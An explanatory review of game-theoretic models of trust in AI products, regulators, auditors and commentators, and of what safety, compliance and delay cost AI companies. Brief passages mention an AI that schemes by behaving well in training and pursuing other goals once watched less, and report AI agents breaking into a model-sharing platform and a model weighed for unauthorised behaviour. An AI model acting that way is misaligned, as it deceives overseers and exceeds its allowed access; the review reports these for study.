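The share of unsafe products depends on what keeps that one user in nine checking. If the careful users check every round, they do as well as blind adopters when the unsafe share is k/0.72, since a check is worth making only if it avoids enough bad rounds. At k = 0.1, that is 14% of developers. If they use the trusting strategy, checking is less of a burden and the break-even share falls to 7%. In this model, the market is therefore safer when careful users use the trusting strategy than when they check every round, because checking remains worthwhile even when fewer products are unsafe.

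The result depends on leaving out developers who behave well for three rounds and then cut corners. Real developers can do this, for instance by replacing a product with a cheaper version once customers have settled in. With the same payoffs, such a developer would earn about 3.78 a round from a blind adopter and 2.40 from a trusting user. If 11% of users followed the trusting strategy and the rest adopted blindly, it would average 3.63 a round, more than the 3.5 a safe developer earns. About 20% of users would have to follow the trusting strategy to make cutting corners this way unprofitable, or 12% if they checked every round.

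*Disentangling trust from cooperation* compares the con artist to an AI system that schemes, behaving well in training and then pursuing other goals once people watch it less closely. That danger, too, depends on how likely users are to check the system after they have come to trust it. Under the payoffs above, betraying even a market in which every user is trusting would become profitable if users checked in fewer than about 4% of rounds.

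### Where the market can settle

Bashir and colleagues look for states to which the market returns after a small disturbance. They find three, and the conditions for them are short:

| Stable outcome | Condition |
|---|---|
| Users refuse, developers are unsafe | Unsafe products harm users |
| Users adopt blindly, developers are unsafe | Unsafe products still benefit users, and F is below s |
| Users adopt blindly, developers are safe | F is above s |

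Every user can rationally adopt an unsafe product if it is better than nothing. If a mediocre review detector is better than none, for example, the agency keeps it, even though a safe one would be much better. Users then have no reason to refuse, so only a penalty can push developers to improve. When Bashir and colleagues gave unsafe products a benefit of 0.8 instead of a loss, adoption was high whether or not trusting strategies were available, and developers became safe only under strong penalties.

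If unsafe products do harm and F is above s, collapse and the cooperative outcome are both stable, and the starting point determines which one occurs. If they do harm and F is below s, collapse is the only stable outcome of the three. Nearly all the detailed runs in the paper use F = 0.1 and s = 0.5, so they fall under the second case.

The market can still avoid collapse there for a long time by cycling, as it did under paid reporting. It cycles around the mixture derived above, in which 89% of users adopt blindly and 11% check. Bashir and colleagues list the mixture of blind adopters and users who check every round as a possible resting point but rule it out, saying it would require more than 100% of developers to be safe. That claim appears to come from a sign error. At their settings, the formula gives a safe share of 1 − k/0.72, which is between 0 and 1 whenever k is below 0.72.

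### What happens as checking becomes more expensive

The paper follows the market with three methods, which differ in how users and developers change their strategies.

The replicator dynamics runs begin with equal numbers of every strategy, and each strategy then grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. At k = 0.1, developers quickly all become safe. At k = 0.5, the market cycles, with blind adoption the most common strategy most of the time and developers swinging between all being safe and all defecting. At k = 1, blind adoption spreads at first, then developers turn unsafe and users end up refusing the system.

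The run at k = 0.1 looks like a success, but it probably shows a long pause and not a final state. With F below s, no market consisting only of safe developers is stable. Blind adopters in such a market earn 0.0475 a round more than trusting users, so they gradually replace them, and once fewer than 11% of users are checking it pays to be unsafe. At k = 0.5 the advantage is five times as large and the erosion that much faster. (The paper reports that the give-up strategy became the most common at k = 0.1. This is hard to square with its payoffs, since trusting users earn more than those who give up whenever most developers are safe.)

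The market fails at k = 1 because checking every round costs the user more than it saves. Against an unsafe developer, it avoids nine bad rounds in ten, which is worth 0.72 a round, so a user facing a cost of 1 would do better to adopt without checking and accept the harm. The give-up strategy costs less in a bad market and is worth using up to a checking cost of about 1.07 at best, but it didn't prevent the failure in this run.

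For smaller markets, Bashir and colleagues simulate 100 users and 100 developers who copy one another with some randomness. New strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or dies out before the next arrives, and the researchers measure how much time the market spends in each uniform state. When k was below about 0.2, trusting and giving up dominated among users. At k = 0.5 and k = 1, these strategies lost their advantage, and users mostly refused when the penalty was low and adopted blindly when it was high. Adoption was higher at every checking cost when users could choose these two strategies.

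Chance plays a large part in these results because imitation depends only weakly on payoffs in the simulations. If every developer is safe and k is 0.1, blind adopters are only about 1.6 times as likely to take over a population of trusting users as trusting users are to take over a population of blind adopters. At k = 1, they are about 110 times as likely. Checking that takes little effort survives here partly because it lowers users' payoffs too little for anyone to notice, which may well be true of real users. A method limited to uniform populations also cannot show a market in which 11% of users check and the others benefit.

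The third method is Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning in which nobody copies anyone else. Each of 100 users and 100 developers keeps an estimate of what every strategy earns. After each encounter, the learner moves its estimate for the strategy it just used 5% of the way towards the latest payoff. It picks the strategy with the highest estimate 95% of the time and otherwise explores by choosing at random.

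Safety lasted longer under these rules. With free checks, developers became safe and users spread evenly over the four adopting strategies. At k = 1, where the market had collapsed under replicator dynamics, blind adoption grew, but enough trusting users remained to keep developers from becoming unsafe. At k = 1.5, trust declined and more developers became unsafe. At k = 2, users who trusted and users who checked every round soon disappeared, developers became unsafe, and users stopped adopting.

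More exploration might keep such a market going, because more users would check the system by chance. At the 5% exploration rate, random choices alone put 3% of users into one of the three checking strategies. At 20%, they would put 12% there, just enough to make safety worthwhile if everyone else adopted blindly. Real users do experiment, but few would keep paying for expensive tests at random, so the lower rate seems more realistic when k is high.

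### Whether a penalty makes checking unnecessary

Bashir and colleagues conclude that the cooperative outcome needs both a penalty larger than the cost of safety and checks that users can afford at least occasionally. Their stability condition is less demanding. As in the one-shot game, a penalty larger than the cost of safety is enough to keep developers safe once users adopt, whatever checking costs. Checking is essential only when the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, because lost sales to careful users must then cover the difference.

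A better argument for wanting both a large penalty and low-cost checks is that the penalty can hold a good market in place without any checks, but low-cost checks make it much easier for a collapsed market to recover. Suppose some users return to a collapsed market with F = 1. If they all adopt without checking, they reward safe and unsafe developers alike apart from the fine, and more than half of all users must return before developers gain by being safe. If they check, 14% is enough. Checking also makes it less risky to return. Adopting without checking beats refusing only if at least 17% of developers are safe, but at k = 0.1 a user who checks every round needs only about 4%.

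A larger fine would have part of the same effect. At F = 5, developers would be better off being safe once 10% of users had returned as blind adopters. But users would still be better off refusing until 17% of developers were safe.

All of this assumes that every unsafe sale is fined. The paper describes F as a punishment for unsafe behaviour that someone detects, but its payoffs deduct F even from unsafe sales to users who never check. In effect, a regulator outside the model inspects every sale at no cost. If the regulator caught only one unsafe sale in five, the fine would have to exceed 2.5, five times the cost of safety, to have the same effect.

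The conclusion changes more if the authorities learn of unsafe products only from users who check. An unsafe developer then keeps the full 4 from every blind adopter and pays the fine only on its single sale to each user who checks, so a fine of any size has no effect if nobody checks. With F = 1, about 13.5% of users would have to check for safety to be more profitable, and raising the fine to 10 would lower that only to about 11%.

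## Models in which the checker has its own incentives

The fines in the previous section came from a regulator that inspected every sale at no cost. Real regulators pay for staff and computing power and compete with AI companies for experts, so they can save money by inspecting less. Journalists and auditors can do the same. If the travel agency relies on one of these checkers instead of testing its review detector itself, it is safe only as long as the checker finds inspecting worthwhile.

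*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators as a third population alongside users and developers. *Applied Mathematics and Computation* published a revised version in 2025.

### Why regulators do nothing

The regulator in this model chooses whether to pay m to monitor developers and enforce the rules. It receives funding R whenever a user adopts a product, for instance from a sales tax. If a monitoring regulator catches an unsafe developer, the developer pays a penalty F and the regulator pays v to punish it.

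The table gives payoffs when the user adopts. The figures in brackets use b = 4, L = 0.4, B = 4, s = 0.5, F = 1.5, R = 4, m = 0.5 and v = 0.5.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Monitors | b (4) | B − s (3.5) | R − m (3.5) |
| Safe | Does nothing | b (4) | B − s (3.5) | R (4) |
| Unsafe | Monitors | −L (−0.4) | B − F (2.5) | R − m − v (3) |
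| Unsafe | Does nothing | −L (−0.4) | B (4) | R (4) |

If the user refuses, a safe developer still loses s and a monitoring regulator still loses m.

Funding is the same whether or not the regulator monitors, because users can't tell the difference. Let x be the share of users who adopt and y the share of developers who are safe. A regulator's gain from monitoring is then

**−m − x(1 − y)v**

A regulator's gain from monitoring is negative in every market. It does not depend on the penalty F, because the developer loses F but the regulator does not receive it. A developer's gain from being safe is xzF − s, where z is the share of regulators that monitor. As regulators copy the ones that earn more, z falls to zero, and no fine is then large enough to make safety profitable. Users end up refusing to adopt if unsafe products harm them, and adopting unsafe products if those are still better than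 nothing.

The argument assumes many regulators, each too small to influence adoption alone. A single national agency might reason that monitoring would lead developers to act safely, persuade users to adopt and so bring in funding of 4 at a cost of 0.5. The model fits private inspection bodies better than a national agency, and Alalawi and colleagues have in mind governments that delegate enforcement to audit firms.

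### Rewards for catching unsafe developers

Suppose the government pays a regulator w for each unsafe developer it catches. The gain from monitoring becomes

**x(1 − y)(w − v) − m**

When all users adopt, monitoring is profitable only while the share of unsafe products is above m/(w − v). In one set of runs w − v was 1.5, so the threshold was a third. The market then circles around a balance point at which a third of products are unsafe and a third of regulators (s/F) monitor. The cycle is the same as in the earlier models, except that here it is regulators who stop checking once few unsafe developers are left to catch.

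Doubling the penalty to 3 would halve the share of regulators that monitor and still leave a third of products unsafe. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect when one AI model audits another, and uses its older name, the "paradox of penalties". Larger rewards do reduce the unsafe share here. If w − v rose to 5, it would fall to 10% at the balance point.

(The 2024 preprint also lists a market with safe developers and idle regulators as stable when unsafe products do harm. This appears to be an error, since any developer in such a market could save s by becoming unsafe.)

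Rewards for regulators can't revive a collapsed market. The government pays a reward only when a user has adopted the unsafe product, so a regulator that monitors a market without users just loses m. In simulations with 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, rewards never led users to adopt if unsafe products harmed them, even though the harm was only a tenth of a safe product's benefit. If unsafe products still had some value to users, users adopted throughout, and higher rewards produced a mixture of safe and unsafe development.

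### Users who judge the regulator

The other remedy is for users to find out whether a regulator does its job and to adopt only if it does. An idle regulator then loses its funding, and the gain from monitoring is

**xR + x(1 − y)(w − v) − m**

The new term, xR, does not shrink as more developers become safe. When every user judges the regulator and every developer is safe, the regulator gains R − m by monitoring. The cooperative outcome is therefore stable without any reward if m < R and s < F.

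At a monitoring cost of 0.5, well below the funding of 4, the simulated markets reached widespread adoption of safe products under active regulators. This happened at every level of reward, whether or not unsafe products did harm. At a monitoring cost of 5, the markets did not reach this outcome. Where unsafe products were still worth 0.8 to users, having users judge the regulator even reduced adoption, because they turned down products that would have given them some benefit.

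A collapsed market can also recover more easily when users judge the regulator. A user who switches from refusing everything to adopting only under a working regulator loses nothing while all regulators are idle, so this strategy can spread by chance. If every developer is unsafe and there is no reward, monitoring becomes profitable once more than m/(R − v), or 14%, of users do this. Those users then suffer some harm until developers respond.

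All this assumes that users know each regulator's reputation accurately and at no cost. The checking cost k now applies to the regulator instead of the product, and the model sets it to zero. One regulator covers many products, so judging the regulator may well cost less than judging every product. But the travel agency is hardly better at judging inspection methods than at judging review detectors. Alalawi and colleagues propose measures that could help, such as a register showing which evaluation belongs to which AI system, and regulators announcing their planned tests. They also suggest academics and commentators could tell users which regulators are effective.

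### Commentators who investigate

Balabanova and colleagues add those commentators as a fourth population. The paid outlet discussed earlier had a fixed accuracy, but here each commentator decides whether to investigate. Investigating costs i and always leads to the right recommendation. A commentator who doesn't investigate guesses, and is right with probability q. A right recommendation improves the commentator's reputation by G and a wrong one damages it by D. If all users follow the recommendations, investigating is worthwhile when

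**i < (1 − q)(G + D)**

Suppose a guess is right half the time and a mistake costs 1. If investigating costs 0.5, any reputational gain from being right makes it worthwhile, but if it costs 5, the gain has to exceed 9.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators, and the cooperative outcome is stable under different conditions:

| Commentators investigate | Besides worthwhile investigation, stability requires |
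|---|---|
| Developers | s < B |
| Regulators | s < F and m < R |

If commentators investigate developers, an unsafe developer loses the whole sale, B, so no fine is necessary. Regulators then stop monitoring, but developers remain safe. If commentators investigate regulators, safety also depends on a large enough fine and on monitoring that regulators can afford. Users are also less protected, because a user who hears that the regulator is doing its job will still adopt an unsafe product if a developer offers one.

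Investigating developers works better than investigating the regulator when both cost the same, as they do in the model, but in reality the costs may differ. A journalist can ask how many inspections an agency carried out last year without knowing how to test an AI system, and the answer is relevant to every product the agency oversees. Where products are very hard to test, investigating the regulator could be the only practical kind of reporting. Neither kind guarantees a recovery, since collapse remains stable in both versions of the model if unsafe products harm users.

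Commentators in the model never become complacent, which is suspicious given how often complacency appears in the other models. This happens because lazy commentators guess, so they are wrong equally often in good and bad markets. If they instead praised every product, they would be wrong only about the unsafe ones, and investigating would be the better strategy only while the unsafe share was above i/(G + D). With an investigation cost (i) of 0.5, a gain (G) of 5 and a loss (D) of 1, that threshold is about 8%. Below it, commentators would stop investigating and unsafe products would return, much as they do when users check products themselves.

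Reputation also works only if readers learn who was right, and with credence goods they often don't. If readers learned the truth in one case out of four, G + D would have to be four times as large to keep commentators investigating.

### Language models in the same roles

Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the game, with one copy of a model in each role. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues did the same with the three-population game of users, developers and regulators. Both papers used GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which are now several generations old.

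In the game with commentators, each copy read a description of its role and a list of payoffs, and had to answer with only its choice. Commentators investigated when the reputational gain was high enough, and developers under investigation mostly made safe products. When commentators investigated regulators instead, developers made safe products less often and, contrary to the theory, most regulators still didn't monitor.

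The three-population results are harder to interpret because the two language models behaved differently. In single-round games, letting users judge the regulator made GPT-4o's users more willing to adopt, its developers more willing to build safely and its regulators more willing to monitor. It had the opposite effect with Mistral Large, where users usually refused to adopt, developers built unsafe products and regulators did not monitor. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players dipped and then recovered.

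Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models respond both to the payoffs and to attitudes to regulation absorbed from their training data, but did not test this. Since the same payoffs led to opposite results, the experiments are weak evidence about how people or agencies would behave. They are more relevant to whether such models should advise regulators, and the conflicting results are a reason for caution there.

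### Paying auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models private auditors that developers must hire by law. A thorough auditor catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time. A cursory auditor never does, but it earns 1 unit more per developer because it doesn't invest in tools and talent. Developers know how thorough their auditor is before they decide how safe to be, but the government can't tell the two types of auditor apart.

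The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, a scheme called "bounty incentives" in the 2023 preprint and "adversarial incentives" in the published version. Or it could give every auditor a standing payment and take it back from those that miss an unsafe developer, which the paper calls "vigilant incentives". The table shows what auditors earn when the bounty or payment is 1.2.

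| Developers' behavior | Bounty, thorough auditor | Bounty, cursory auditor | Standing payment, thorough auditor | Standing payment, cursory auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row describes developers who have adapted to their auditors. When a bounty pays auditors for finding violations, a thorough auditor deters those violations, so it bears the cost of good work and earns nothing. In the simulations, auditors learned not to invest in thorough audits, and developers stayed unsafe.

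A bigger bounty doesn't solve the problem. The comparison looks a little unfair because a bounty of 1.2 is too small to pay for thorough work even when every developer is unsafe. With a bounty of 2, thorough auditors would earn 0.2 in that case, but they would still earn −1 once developers had adapted. If cursory audits caught the occasional violation, a bigger bounty would do harm, because only cursory auditors would have violations to catch.

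Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that stronger incentives to enforce the law lead to more violations when the inspector moves first. In Alalawi and colleagues' game, neither side sees the other's choice in advance, and higher rewards reduce the unsafe share. The case against bounties therefore depends on developers knowing how hard the auditor will look. A company will probably know this about an auditor who has access to its systems for a month, but is less likely to know it about someone who buys the product and tests it unannounced.

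With the standing payment, a thorough auditor facing adapted developers keeps its money and a cursory one loses it. Thorough work is the better choice if

**payment > extra cost of thoroughness / (1 − p²)**

where p is the chance that a cursory auditor catches an unsafe developer. (The square appears to reflect an auditor that must catch both of two competing developers.) The payment has to exceed 1 if cursory audits catch nothing, and 1.33 if they catch half of unsafe developers.

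Even this scheme doesn't keep every auditor thorough. If developers become safe out of habit, regardless of how auditors behave, a cursory auditor earns 1.2 and a thorough one earns 0.2. Auditors then become less thorough, and some developers become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues also tried combining the schemes. Paying 20% of the money as bounties made the system fail, while paying 10% weakened it only slightly. The payoffs suggest that this is because a thorough auditor collects only the standing part of the payment once developers have adapted. Thorough auditing costs 1, which the standing part covers when bounties are 10% of the money (1.08) but not when they are 20% (0.96). With more money in total, a larger share could probably go to bounties without the system failing.

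The more serious difficulty is that the model assumes the government always discovers what the auditors missed. If it discovered a miss only half the time, the payment would have to be above 2 to make thorough auditing worthwhile, and if it did so one time in five, the payment would have to be above 5. Bova and colleagues accept that the government needs its own capacity to monitor AI companies. They also consider fining negligent auditors, which can drive out cursory auditing but may also drive out good auditors if they risk large fines for honest misses.

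An auditor's incentives also depend on who pays its ordinary fees. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors competing for contracts from the companies they evaluate may end up "rubber stamping" those companies.

### The risk of over-regulation

Developers in this model race to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety makes a developer faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A developer caught skipping safety must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

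In the model, the need for auditing depends on the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by the speed advantage of skipping safety. When prizes are large and there is no auditing, developers choose safety by themselves if this product is below one-third, while society is better off with safety whenever it is below 1. (The paper prints these inequalities the wrong way round.) Auditing is useful between those two values. If skipping safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast, this corresponds to a disaster risk between 33% and 78%, and if it makes them four times as fast, between 75% and 92%. At risks below these ranges, careful development wastes time in the model, and an auditor who enforces it is over-regulating.

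The standing payment limits this because auditors who can neither deter nor catch unsafe developers lose their money and stop investing. If the payment is too generous, they keep investing anyway. Based on the payoffs above, this should require a payment of about 2.8, but the paper reports that it already happens at 2. Bova and colleagues recommend paying only somewhat more than the minimum, and find that a detection rate of about 60% is best for society in their basic setting.

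They also compare private auditors with a government that inspects developers directly at the same detection rate. The government deters all unsafe behavior in the range where safety is desirable, but over-regulates far more outside that range because it never stops inspecting. The comparison assumes that auditors are self-interested while the government always does thorough work. If public regulators cut corners too, as Alalawi and colleagues assume, direct regulation would deter less unsafe behavior and might also over-regulate less.

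How much these results matter depends on who a disaster harms. In the basic version of the model, it harms only the developer that took the risk, and social welfare is the sum of the developers' payoffs. When Bova and colleagues add harm to outsiders equal to 20% of the benefit of getting the technology quickly, auditing improves welfare much more. If the harm to outsiders is large enough, over-regulation stops being an important concern and higher payments become justifiable.

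Those systems also come from only a few companies, while the main results assume 50 developers. With ten developers, their behavior was more erratic and the standing payment prevented less unsafe development. Reducing the number of auditors to ten made no difference, but the model leaves out competition among auditors and collusion with the companies they audit.

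## What safety costs the companies that build and deploy AI

In the models so far, a single developer pays a single safety cost, s. In practice, the cost has several parts, and more than one company may pay it. For example, the travel agency's review detector probably runs on a large language model that its developer rents from a bigger company, and either company could pay to make the detector safer.

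AI companies bear the cost of making a product safe, the cost of proving that it is safe, and the cost of delay. OpenAI faced all three in 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To make its systems safe, the company monitors its models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also bore a cost of delay when it paused part of its training for two weeks. As for proof, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue training their most capable models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

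### Who pays to make a product safe

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing companies that build on it. The paper's own example is a group of travel agencies whose customer-service chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, not the provider, bear the cost of such accidents, through fines or lost reputation. Events happen in this order:

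1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and train on.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale is

**a + h/N^g**

where a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, h is the size of the avoidable accident costs, N is the amount of safety data and g is how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates. If g is 0.5, four times the data halves the avoidable cost, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times the data.

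The provider's data is less relevant to an agency than the agency's own, so n units from the provider are worth only n^ρ of the agency's units, with ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.75, for example, 10,000 units from the provider are worth 1,000 of the agency's.

An agency adds data until another unit would cost more than it saves. When g is 0.5, an agency whose accidents are eight times as expensive aims for four times as much data. The provider's data counts towards this target, and the agency collects only the rest. The provider's data therefore lowers the agency's costs, but makes the chatbot safer only if it exceeds the target on its own.

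The provider doesn't pay for accidents, but it still earns something from safety because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model. However, the provider receives only part of what the agencies gain. Suppose eight agencies each want the equivalent of 400 units of their own data, a unit costs 1 no matter who collects it, ρ is 0.75, and bargaining gives the provider half of each agency's gain from using the model.

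| | Best for the provider | Best for provider and agencies together |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's data | 81 | 1,296 |
| Its worth to each agency | 27 | 216 |
| Data each agency adds | 373 | 184 |
| Total cost | 3,065 | 2,768 |

Collecting the larger amount would cost the provider another 1,215 and save the agencies 1,512. The provider would receive only half of that saving, 756, in fees, so it stops at 81 units. The chatbots are equally safe in both columns, but the agencies spend more duplicating one another's work in the first. They would be better off jointly paying the provider to collect more, but each negotiates alone.

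The example assumes a flat subscription. An agency would agree to pay less in total if the provider charged for each use, because the fee would raise the cost of every sale and the agency would lose customers to its rivals if it passed that cost on. If the agencies' services are close substitutes (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1), the provider would collect only about 16 units from per-use fees.

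Competition has the opposite effect on the agencies. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. At the same settings, two competing agencies would each aim for about 1.4 times the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. With eight agencies, each would aim for about 3.2 times that amount.

This may not be too much safety work from the public's point of view. Tsoy also calculates a measure of welfare that includes what customers gain from lower prices. By this measure, two agencies fall about 8% short of the best amount of data and eight exceed it by about 20%. The measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. Each agency has less reason to spend on safety when it has more competitors. With eight agencies instead of two, each has fewer sales to protect and aims for about 40%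 less data. The provider's incentive grows with the number of agencies because they all benefit from the same data, and in a large enough market the provider may do all the safety work.

These results depend on accidents costing the agencies something. If customers and regulators noticed only one accident in four, h would fall to a quarter of its value, the agencies would aim for about 40% as much data, and avoidable accidents would become almost 60% more frequent. So in this model as well, agencies spend less on safety when checking is costly for users, because fewer accidents are noticed.

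### Minimum safety rules

A government could require a minimum level of safety from the agencies or from the provider. In Tsoy's model, a minimum for the agencies has no effect if they already exceed it. A higher minimum makes them add data, and the provider never responds by collecting less. A minimum for the provider doesn't reduce safety either. In the example above, requiring 1,296 units from the provider would leave the chatbots as safe as before and save the industry 297. But if either rule is too strict, the agencies may stop using the model or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

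Making the provider liable for accidents may not increase investment in safety. If a government moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and safety investment stays the same. Adding liability for the provider without reducing the agencies' liability can increase investment, but it also makes the business less profitable, and investment falls if most of the added cost is for accidents that no amount of data would prevent.

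*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) concludes, more worryingly, that weak safety regulation can backfire. In the simplest version of its model, a provider brings a general-purpose model to some level of safety, and a specialist company then raises that level further. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and here the two companies split it evenly.

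| Rule | Provider's improvement | Specialist's improvement | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum safety level of 0.4 lowers the product's safety from 0.5, the level it reaches without any rule, to 0.4. The provider knows that the specialist has to reach the minimum even without help, so it stops spending on safety, and the specialist does only what the rule requires. If the companies split the revenue evenly, this happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, while a lower one has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this way however the companies divide the revenue, unless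 one of them takes everything.

A strict rule for the specialist alone produces a safe product but leaves the specialist with no profit. Rules for both companies produce the same safety and leave both better off than they would be with no rule. The companies could not reach this outcome just by promising to, because once the provider had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had agreed to.

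The two papers reach different conclusions about weak rules largely because they assume the companies agree on how to divide the money at different times. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the provider has invested, so a provider that leaves more work to its clients gets lower fees. In the other model, they agree on the split before the provider invests, and the provider keeps its share however little it does. A large client that renegotiates every year is closer to the first case. A small developer with a long contract is closer to the second, where a rule that covers only the finished product is risky. Both papers give some support to a moderate minimum requirement for the provider.

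### What proof costs

A company can build a safe product and still need to show that it is safe. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems to show that the systems meet its standards. The law firm CMS lists conformity assessments, quality management systems and continuous monitoring among the duties. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the agency's review detector probably isn't. Some developers will also have to pay outside auditors or publish reports.

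In a 2021 study for the European Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and two consultancies estimated that complying with AI regulation would cost 17% of total investment in AI, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*. For a system that costs €170,000 to develop, that would be about €29,000.

A quality management system is a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. CEPS (2021) estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

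These figures led to a public dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, calculated that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years and warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, roughly the top of the CEPS range plus a year's maintenance. Tech Monitor reported that an EU official called that claim false and said the think tank had confused the Commission's impact assessment with a supporting study. CEPS objected that only a company without any quality management system would pay the full amount, and that its later products would cost less.

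The Commission left quality management out of its own estimate. Its staff argued that counting these procedures would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). That may well be true of the average company, but a start-up selling its first product is the least likely to have them, so the think tank's figure is closer to the truth for start-ups. The total also depends on how many systems count as high-risk.

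The cost is also largely fixed, meaning it hardly depends on how much a company sells. If a developer spreads the set-up cost over five years, the CEPS figures come to between €110,000 and €137,400 a year.

| Developer's annual revenue | Yearly cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| €500,000 | 22–27% |
| €1 million | 11–14% |
| €10 million | 1.1–1.4% |
| €1 billion | 0.011–0.014% |

Portfolio Adviser reported another claim by the Center for Data Innovation, that the Act would cut profits by 40% at a company that has revenue of €10 million and deploys a high-risk system. This figure fits a company that makes €1 million in profit and pays the whole €400,000 in one year. If the cost were spread over five years, the reduction would be 11% to 14%. At a company a tenth the size with the same profit margin, the cost would wipe out the profit.

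Fixed costs also change the simple game of users and developers, where safety is profitable only if at least s/B of users check. Suppose a hiring program sells for €1,000 a year, and a careless developer saves the €110,000 and loses only the customers who check. Safety is then worth the expense only if at least 110 customers check. With 10,000 customers, safety costs €11 per customer, and 1.1% of them have to check. With 1,000 customers, 11% have to. A large developer can expect to have 110 careful customers, but a small one with 100 customers would lose money on safety even if all of them checked.

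For the largest models, compliance is a minor expense. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in each general-purpose model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 computing operations, even under the strictest draft of the rules. The comparison with 17% is rough because the duties for these models differ from those for high-risk systems, and The Future Society used its estimate to argue for stricter rules. Industry groups give higher estimates. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a 2025 study by the German AI Association that put certification at more than €200,000 and operating costs at €300,000 a year, about four times what CEPS expected for maintaining a quality management system. Still, the gap between large and small developers is too wide to be explained by the choice of estimate.

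The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reported in May that the EU had postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Many companies could not realistically have met the earlier date because the EU had not finished the guidance and technical standards they needed. The extension delays the cost of proving compliance but doesn't reduce it. It also puts developers who prepared for the original date at a disadvantage, since they may bear the expense for 16 months while their rivals don't.

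### What delay costs

While a company tests and corrects a product, it earns nothing from it and its rivals can catch up. The clearest recent examples come from OpenAI, which strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring during a two-week pause in the summer of 2026. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold when it announced the pause in August. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no amount. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

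In September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model planned for October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month it also said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

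Governments can also delay releases. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

Unlike the cost of proof, the cost of delay grows with sales. Suppose a new model has six months before rivals match it. If its developer releases it a month late and the rivals don't wait, it loses a sixth of that period, whether it earns €10,000 a month or €100 million. Delay therefore gives large companies a much stronger reason to cut corners than paperwork does. (A small company may still suffer more if it runs out of cash while it waits.)

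The loss also depends on what competitors do. If every company has to wait the same month, the developer keeps its six-month lead and only receives the money later. A rule that binds all of them can therefore reduce the cost of delay even if safety tests take just as long. OpenAI made a similar argument in late 2026 when it proposed shared safety thresholds. It said that pausing its own training and evaluation had hurt it competitively and that a company holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in rules that slow its rivals, but its argument matches the racing model of Bova and colleagues, in which skipping safety gives a developer an advantage by making it faster than the others.

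A company that delays a model for safety may not get much credit for it, because customers can't tell whether the release is late for safety reasons or because the product works badly unless someone independent can confirm the reason.

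## An experiment on quality labels for AI systems

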